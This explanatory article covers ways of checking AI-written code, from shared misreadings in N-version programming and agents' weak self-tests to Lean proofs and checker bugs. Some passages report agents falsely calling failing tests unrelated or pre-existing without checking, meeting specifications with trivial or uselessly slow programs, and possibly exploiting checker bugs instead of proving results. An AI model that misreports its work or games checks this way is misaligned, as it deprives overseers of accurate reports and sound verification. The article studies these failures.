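One way to catch a misreading is to have another agent write the tests from the specification, without seeing the program. Suppose each agent misreads 9.5 percent of requirements, and there is only one way to misread each. If the agents' mistakes are independent, both misread 0.9 percent of requirements (0.095²), so the tests catch about nine in ten of the program's misreadings.

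But some requirements are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of them are ambiguous and each agent misreads those half the time, while it misreads the rest 5 percent of the time. The average is still 9.5 percent, but the chance that both agents misread the same requirement is now

0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.027

That is three times the earlier figure, even though the agents never communicated. Adding a third agent lowers it to 1.3 percent, but it would be 0.09 percent if the agents' misreadings were independent. Nearly all the remaining misreadings are of the ambiguous requirements.

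The chance that two separate workers make the same mistake is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of that rate across requirements. If a single agent writes both the program and the tests from one reading of the requirements, the tests catch none of its misreadings, and the error rate stays at 9.5 percent.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority answer. Some supporters also proposed testing the versions against each other by running two of them on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the answers. Both ideas depend on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

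Butler and Finelli challenged this assumption by citing Knight and Leveson's experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of another program they trusted.

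Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. A student who forgot this case in the program would probably forget it in the tests too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which sometimes gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding.

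Knight and Leveson attributed these two faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults, so a clearer one might not have prevented these two.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to them. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with 48 programs written in three programming languages by coding agents using models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

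Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have failed about 416 tests each on average, which is slightly worse than the average for a single program. Voting removes a mistake only if just one of the three programs makes it.

Using different models makes shared mistakes less common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting produced less than 30 percent of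 the expected gain.

### CodeT: choosing the largest group that agrees

In 2022, Microsoft researchers applied the idea of agreement to programs and tests together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used one language model to write both. For the HumanEval exercises, the method worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 100 programs for each exercise. The researchers first removed the example inputs and outputs from the description, so the model had only the words to go on.
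2. The same model wrote a large number of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. CodeT ran every program on every test and grouped together the programs that passed exactly the same tests.
4. It gave each group a score equal to the number of programs in the group multiplied by the number of tests they passed.
5. It submitted a program from the group with the highest score.

For example, suppose two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores only 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT submits one of the first two programs, even though it passes fewer tests.

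With the strongest Codex model, a program picked at random was correct 47.0 percent of the time, and CodeT's choice was correct 65.8 percent of the time. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1 percent of the exercises, so CodeT achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain without any human-written tests. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing the largest group, as AlphaCode did, gave a correct program only 55.1 percent of the time. The model's expected answers therefore helped CodeT choose correct programs, even though some were wrong.

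The method helped less on hard problems. On CodeContests, it raised the share solved from 0.7 to 2.1 percent, although the model had written at least one correct program for 13.9 percent of the problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard generated tests that are probably invalid.

### When does agreement mean that an answer is right?

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the online shop. Of these, 40 are correct and 60 are wrong, ten with each of six different mistakes. The model also writes 20 tests in the same proportions, so eight have the right answer and two match each mistake. The correct group scores 40 × 8 = 320, and each wrong group scores 10 × 2 = 20.

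Now suppose all 60 wrong programs ignore the discount, and so do 12 of the 20 tests. The wrong group then wins by 720 to 320. The share of correct programs is the same in both cases, but in the second the wrong programs all make the same mistake as the wrong tests.

Agreement therefore points to the right answer if the right reading is the most common one, even if fewer than half the programs share it. With more programs and tests, agreement points more reliably to the most common reading, whether it is right or wrong.

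In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, researchers had model-written programs vote on the correct output for 1,795 test inputs from contest problems. In 15 cases, less than 1 percent, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one, which had come from human-written solutions. But all the voting programs had already passed the problems' public examples, and contest problems are usually much more precise than ordinary requests for software.

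### What does a passing self-test show?

On larger jobs, an agent's own tests can be almost uninformative. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 features to build, based on the history of real open-source projects. Each feature had two to ten stages, and at each stage the agent had to extend its own earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests, but never saw their results on the hidden tests.

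The agents ended 73.8 percent of stages with a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, only slightly more than the 50.4 percent for all stages. When the agent's last test had failed, 45.2 percent still passed the hidden tests. These figures imply that using the self-tests as a filter would accept about 70 percent of incorrect programs and reject about 23 percent of correct ones.

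One reason is that agents tend to keep working until their tests pass, so good and bad work often end the same way. Whether the previous stage had been correct was much more informative:

| Previous stage | All next stages that passed the hidden tests | Next stages with a passing self-test that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In about 95 percent of cases where the agent failed a stage, it never noticed the error and built new code on top of it. Its tests rarely went back to earlier stages.

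Testing every requirement helped only a little. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages where the agent had tested every stated requirement, had no earlier failure to deal with and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 54.4 percent of these cases the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, and in 24.3 percent it had missed a case or finished only part of the work. Logic errors and misreadings were therefore more common than omissions in this group, which excludes stages where the agent hadn't tested every requirement.

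Overly strict hidden tests don't seem to explain the result. In a sample of 60 such stages, the first behavior the agent got wrong was stated in a specification in 34, implied by a specification in 12, and implied by the agent's starting code in 14.

The agents also tended to ignore failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated or had existed before the agent started. It had checked this on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

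### Does a separate tester find more?

Sion and April tested whether a tester who hasn't seen the builder's work does better. They used three small web services, each with ten specified requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service five times and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, leaving no real mistakes to find, so Sion and April measured how many of 46 deliberate faults each set of tests caught. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and none caused the visible tests to fail.

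The separate testers worked in a new session with no access to the builder's conversation or tests. They wrote some tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the program.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught, on average | Tests with a wrong expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| The same model in a new session | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a new session | 85.1% | 2.3% |

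The same model in a new session caught 11 of the faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. GPT-5.5 did worse than the Claude tester on 13 faults and better on none. But it may have been the weaker tester, and the study compared only one pair, so this doesn't show that using a different company's model is useless.

The two testers differed on faults in features that the builder had written correctly but never tested. In one service, for example, each payment request carried a key so that a customer who retried wouldn't pay twice. The key had to belong to the customer, not to the login session. The builder always got this right, but in ten chances its tests never caught a fault that tied the key to the session or a similar fault in another feature. The separate tester caught these faults six times. The missing tests did no harm to the original programs,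 but a later change could have broken either feature without making any of the builder's tests fail.

The study doesn't show how well a new session catches misreadings, because the builder didn't make any. But it suggests that having the model write tests before it sees the program could help prevent them. When the same model did this, it often asked about points that the researchers had deliberately left open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. The builder never asked about these points. An answer from the person who wrote the specification would settle each one for both the program and the tests.

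Even a few wrong tests can block many correct programs. When Sion and April required programs to pass every test from the Claude tester, 8 of the 15 correct programs failed. They first counted 14 failures because their software had been running some of the tests incorrectly.

### Running every test on every patch

When an agent's program fails a test the same agent wrote, either the program or the test could be wrong. Comparing several agents' work can help show which. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) had four agents each write a test for a reported bug and a patch to fix it, then ran every test on every patch, for 16 results. A test that every patch fails is probably too strict, while a patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug. Each agent saw the results for its own test and patch, revised both and tried again, for three rounds.

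They measured the quality of the tests on SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark for tests that detect reported bugs:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent writes only a test | 71.3% |
| One agent writes a test and a patch | 77.4% |
| Four agents share results for one round | 84.1% |
| Four agents share results for three rounds, then vote | 86.4% |

Agents wrote better tests when they also wrote the patch, perhaps because an agent learns what to test for by trying to fix the bug. This supports letting the builder write tests, as long as they are also checked against somebody else's work.

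Seeing other agents' results seemed to help more than extra rounds of work. On 42 tasks, agents that saw only results from their own tests and patches solved 63.1 percent, while those that saw one another's solved 66.7 percent, a difference of only one or two tasks. The full method cost 12 times as much as a single agent, but one round cost a third as much as the full method and brought most of the improvement.

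The patches improved much less than the tests. Three rounds raised the share of bugs fixed from 57.8 to 59.8 percent. All four agents also used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Gokul and colleagues warn that comparing the agents' results won't reveal a bug that they all miss.

### Finding inputs is easier than judging answers

Agents are very good at writing test cases that people omitted. The larger experiment in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* used 20,375 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. For each problem, an agent was given the description and one human solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. The expected outputs came from a majority of eight accepted human solutions, not from the agent.

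Inputs from OpenAI's Codex agent showed that 589 of the accepted programs (2.9 percent) were wrong. Five agents together found 906 wrong programs. Among the rejected programs with wrong logic, the agents' inputs caught 92 to 93 percent, nearly as many as the 94 percent caught by AtCoder's own tests. The same number of random inputs caught about 83 percent.

The expected outputs needed more careful checking. The original eight accepted programs had agreed on the wrong output for 125 of the Codex agent's findings, which the researchers withdrew after polling many more accepted programs. A shared mistake on a single problem caused 123 of these false alarms. Across the five agents, the researchers also discarded the evidence against 1,094 programs because those programs had failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules.

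A complete checker is harder to write, because it has to accept every valid solution, including ones its writer didn't think of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks involving calling tools, changing records or editing code. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4 percent of valid ones.

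In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, checkers that rejected everything caused at least 87.9 percent of each model's wrong rejections. Generating more programs can't make up for such a checker, because none will pass.

In one checker for a banking task, the agent listed the permitted operations but left out a harmless one that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that operation, so the checker rejected them all. The agent's trial solution didn't include it, and the agent submitted the checker without ever getting that solution to pass.

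Other agents confirmed that their checkers accepted a correct solution, but tried only solutions that fitted their own assumptions. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, so the researchers suggest varying something the task leaves open, such as which file a programmer edits, and checking that the solution still passes. They haven't measured how well this works.

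### Can training make models better testers?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, worked out when a model's own tests are good enough to choose between its programs. Let α be the chance that a test has a wrong expected answer. Let δ be the chance that a test has the right answer and a given wrong program fails it, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If the builder picks the program that passes the most tests, and at least one of N programs is correct, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most

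(N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

where K is the number of independent tests. This holds only if δ is larger than α.

With 32 programs, δ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, about 320 tests are enough to keep the chance of a wrong choice below 5 percent. If α rises to 0.2, that number rises to about 1,300. When 60 percent of the shop's tests ignore the discount, α is 0.6 and δ is 0.4, so the formula gives no guarantee, and more tests would make the wrong choice more likely.

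Xu and colleagues trained models to lower α and raise δ, in that order. At first, the model earned a reward for any new test that a known correct program passed. Later, it earned one only if a particular wrong program also failed the test. Starting with the second reward didn't work well, because the model almost never earned it.

The table shows results for a small model with 7 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench. The last two columns show how often the chosen program was correct when the model wrote 32 programs and one test for each.

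| | One program | Chosen with its own tests | Chosen with its own tests and the public ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| After training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Before training, the public tests alone gave 46.0 percent, so adding the model's own tests to them made almost no difference, although its tests were useful when there were no public ones. After training, the model's own tests alone gave a better result than the public tests had before training, partly because the model was also writing better programs. The training needs a correct program for every practice problem.

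## What can serve as a stronger filter than a test suite?

Agents find good test inputs more easily than they work out the correct outputs, so a stronger filter needs another way to judge outputs. The available methods range from the weakest, which needs only the program, to a proof that the program meets an exact statement of what it must do.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. Nobody has to supply the correct outputs, because a crash is almost always a fault.

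Random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion (256^4) of beginning that way. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which code each input runs, keeps any input that reaches new code, and makes small changes to it. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. The fuzzer finds all four bytes in about 4,000 tries if it changes one of them at random on each try.

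Like Dawkins's program, the fuzzer depends on partial credit. If the program being tested compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

A fuzzer also can't detect a wrong answer. Candidate A, which drops the number 1 from a list, never crashes.

### Comparing the candidates with one another

Differential testing runs several programs on the same input and looks for differences. If the specification allows only one answer, two programs that disagree can't both be right. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use this to choose between candidates when there are no tests at all. Their system, DiffCodeGen, works as follows:

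1. A language model writes several candidates. To make them differ, the system samples at random, keeps several of the most probable outputs, or rewords the request in 18 ways, one of which adds an irrelevant remark about ice cream.
2. The system fuzzes one candidate and saves the inputs that reached new code.
3. It runs every candidate on those inputs and sorts the candidates into two groups by how similar their outputs are.
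4. It submits the program closest to all the others in the larger group.

CodeT also relies on agreement, but it needs a model to write tests with expected answers. DiffCodeGen makes no further calls to a model once it has the candidates. On LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen took about 20 percent as long as earlier methods when the models ran locally, and about 5 percent as long when they were reached over the internet.

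The vote picks the wrong program when most candidates share a mistake. It can also miss differences between candidates, because the inputs come from fuzzing only one of them. If that candidate has no code for leap years, for example, nothing steers the fuzzer towards the dates on which the others would give different answers.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a person or an agent writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For a compression program, one such rule is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. Checking this rule on a few random files would have exposed GenProg's faulty patches to gzip, without anyone having to work out what the compressed files should contain.

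It is hard to think of enough rules. A program that never changes a file also obeys this rule, so the tester needs another, such as one requiring a long run of identical letters to get shorter. Even with good rules, the tool tries only a sample of inputs, so the rule of three still limits what a pass can show.

### Comparison with a reference program

A reference program gives the expected output for any input, as GCC did for Carlini's C compiler. It can also reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. Sending the same requests to Next.js and vinext could have exposed the missing rule about login details, but only if two users requested the same page.

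Comparing a candidate's output with a reference program's requires a program that already does the job, so this method suits replacements, translations and faster versions better than new products. Sometimes a slow, simple program can serve as the reference for a fast one. OpenAI's o3 checked its own contest solutions this way. A candidate must reproduce the reference's mistakes to pass, and a correct program fails if it gives a different answer that the specification also allows.

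### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite. A tool makes small changes to a working program, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered programs fail the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes judged test suites this way, as did Sion and April.

The function that returns the positive numbers in a list contains the condition `x > 0`. Changing it to `x < 0` or `x != 0` makes the program fail the original three tests. If it is changed to `x > 1` or `x >= 0`, the program still passes, because no test contains a 1 or a 0. The suite therefore catches two of these four faults, and the two it misses show that it needs to test 0 and 1. Adding a test with the input [0, 1, 5] and the answer [1, 5] catches both.

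Some changes don't affect what the program does. For whole numbers, `x >= 1` means the same as `x > 0`, so no test can detect a swap between them, and someone has to identify such changes and leave them out of the score. The score also covers only the kinds of faults that the tool plants, which are mostly small slips, whereas a builder may have misread the whole task.

### Formal verification

All of these methods run a program on a finite number of inputs, whereas formal verification can cover every input. The builder writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and a proof checker accepts the pair only if every step of the proof is valid. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

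*Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the item at position k from a list, counting from zero. The specification's precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. Its postcondition is that the result is one item shorter, the items before position k are unchanged, and every later item has moved one place to the left. The theorem to prove is that the output meets the postcondition for every list and k that meet the precondition.

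If the specification and the checker are both right, no wrong program can pass. The accuracy ceiling is then 100 percent, extra attempts can only help, and the check doesn't have to get stricter as the number of candidates grows. It is also safe to let the builder see the specification and run the checker any number of times, because a program that stores a few answers can't satisfy a theorem about every input.

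A wrong program can therefore get through only if the specification doesn't match what its writer meant or the checker accepts an invalid proof. A faulty compiler or processor can still make a correct program run incorrectly, but that happens after filtering.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out

A theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out such a filter. Under this theorem, if some programs have a given property in their behavior and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. Correctness is such a property.

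Checking a proof is easier, because the proof comes with the program and the checker only has to go through a finite number of steps. If it rejects the proof, the program may still be correct. In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, the checker is sound but not complete. The builder also doesn't have to handle every possible program, because it can abandon one that is hard to prove correct and write another.

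Proofs do get stuck on a few tasks, including the halving-and-tripling task from the programming competition that Shape of Code described. Proving that a program for this task always finishes would prove the Collatz conjecture. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that a task in CLEVER, a set of 161 exercises in writing verified programs, also depends on this conjecture, which was still open at the time.

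### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and writes this specification: for every input, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The following Lean code contains a program and a proof that it meets the specification.

```
def mySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Int) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
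  simp [mySort]
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the checker correctly accepts it. The writer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Several obvious repairs are still too weak. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the input [2, 1, 2].

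| Requirement added to "the output is in order" | Wrong program that still passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Returns an empty list | [] |
| The output is as long as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| The output contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | Drops repeats | [1, 2] |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | None | – |

The last requirement allows only one output for each input. Under the original specification, a machine that generates many candidates and keeps the first one accepted could easily end up with a program that always returns the empty list, since few programs are easier to write or to prove correct.

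Even the full specification sets no limit on running time, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order of the numbers until it found one that was sorted. With 20 different numbers there are 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes meet formal specifications with such impractically slow programs when nothing rules them out.

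Ordinary tests can catch such oversights. A single test with the input [2, 1] and the answer [1, 2] rejects the empty list. Testers can also check the specification itself by giving it wrong outputs and confirming that it rejects them, which amounts to mutation testing of the specification. Ye and colleagues did this for every task in their collection. For the removal function, the specification has to reject [1, 2, 4] as the result of removing 3 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

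### How well do models write verified code?

VERINA, Ye and colleagues' collection of 189 small tasks, has a median of nine lines of code per task. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks in one attempt and a sound and complete specification for 52.3 percent, but a valid proof for only 4.9 percent.

Proving has improved a lot since then. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, in which an agent running Anthropic's Fable 5 divides a proof among other agents, sometimes more than 300. The first two results in the table come from Ye and colleagues, and the others from Ganguly and colleagues.

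| System | VERINA tasks proved |
|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | 4.9% |
| Goedel Prover V2, one attempt | 11.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 attempts | 68.8% |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 84.7% |
| EasyProver, one attempt | 100% proved or refuted |

A refutation proves that the statement is false, so a builder who gets one knows that the program or its specification needs fixing. EasyProver was given both the program and the statement, so its score doesn't measure how well it writes programs or statements.

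Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks. Agents wrote solutions to LeetCode problems in Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what the programs should do. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 such statements (52.7 percent) with 30 minutes for each, and left nearly all the rest undecided. Its success rate fell from 66.7 percent on easy problems to 37.6 percent on hard ones. The proofs are difficult partly because numbers in a real program have a fixed size, so a proof has to show that no sum grows too large to store. It also has to show that every loop ends and that the program never reads past the end of a list. As a filter, EasyProver would reject many correct programs because it couldn't prove them correct in time.

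CLEVER tests whether an agent can go from a description in words to a program proved correct. The agent's specification counts only if the agent can prove it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. In the original evaluation, no model completed more than one of the 161 tasks. When Sosso and colleagues tested 2026 agents, the best completed 59.

Many of the remaining failures came from the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen specifications used "P and Q" where they needed "if P, then Q". For the removal function, this would turn "if k is within the list, the result is one item shorter" into "k is within the list, and the result is one item shorter". The second is false whenever k is too large, so no program can meet it for every input.

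An over-strict specification like this tends to be easy to notice, because agents fail to prove any program correct against it. A weak one is harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references. Trying to write and prove programs exposed only about half of the errors, while comparing two specifications written from the same description exposed most of them. An earlier check with property-based testing had flagged only 18 tasks.

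Claude did much better when it worked from its own specifications. It wrote an acceptable specification, a program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2 percent) in at least one of two attempts. The proofs are certain, but Claude itself judged whether the specifications were acceptable, with the researchers inspecting its work. A builder that writes its own specification can misread the request as easily as one that writes its own tests.

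### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect filter in mathematics, where people can often state exactly what they want in a line or two. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, it was the only theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges that still had no computer-checked proof.

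Anthropic did so in September 2026, when a researcher directed dozens of agents that wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. A grader checked each finished proof. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many tokens.

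The agents started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the September proof. Someone had therefore already done much of the work of dividing up the problem.

Proofs suit this kind of teamwork because checked parts can be trusted. Each tested part of a program may still have bugs, and that risk adds up across parts, but a proof doesn't become less reliable as agents add checked lemmas. A misstated milestone can waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the checker has to accept every step of the proof, so only the final statement has to match what people meant.

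### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. It says that every zero of this function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2.

Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but nobody had to. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day after checking four things:

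1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

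Only the first point needed human judgment, and people had already judged it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so whoever wrote the proof could not have weakened it. The other checks were mechanical and fairly quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes.

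Other computer-checked results need more care over the first and third points. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof. Proving something weaker than intended is more dangerous. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

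No checker verifies the translation of words into formal statements. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no algorithm can always translate faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general even harder than determining whether a program ever stops. They also show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. The formal theorem still holds, but its proof doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

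### Mistakes in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel, the small part of Lean that verifies proofs. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

The false proof had also passed an independent checker, nanoda, but only in an old version with a different bug that its developers had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design. As Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs, having several versions protects against a mistake only if they don't share it.

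A builder that makes many attempts could find such a bug instead of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an agent try this unprompted, but AI was finding bugs in Lean's checkers so quickly that a better checker was urgently needed. The result was con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. A Rust version guards against faults in Lean's compiler, which the proof doesn't cover. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

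Con-leche is also a good example of verified software written by a machine. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. But it had an unusually clear requirement, never to accept a proof of something false.

### Why most software has no such statement

A specification that is as long as the program it describes is about as easy to get wrong as the program. In VERINA, the longest program has 38 lines and the longest specification has 62. Specifications are rarely as short, relative to their programs, as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is relative to the agents' proof, which takes nearly two million lines to prove a one-line statement.

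Even in mathematics, a statement can be too long to check at a glance. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. A specification for a web browser would need far more, because it would have to define text layout, fonts, scripts, security rules and how to handle the many pages that contain mistakes.

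People also leave much of what they want from software unwritten until something violates it. A specification based on the documentation and tests for Next.js would have omitted the rule about login details that vinext broke. The reviewer who objected to a change in Pydantic's public format did so only after seeing the code. Other requirements, such as making a page easy to use, have no agreed formal meaning.

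Builders can still prove the requirements they can state. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They use differential testing to compare the model with the code customers run. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only tests check that the code behaves like the model.
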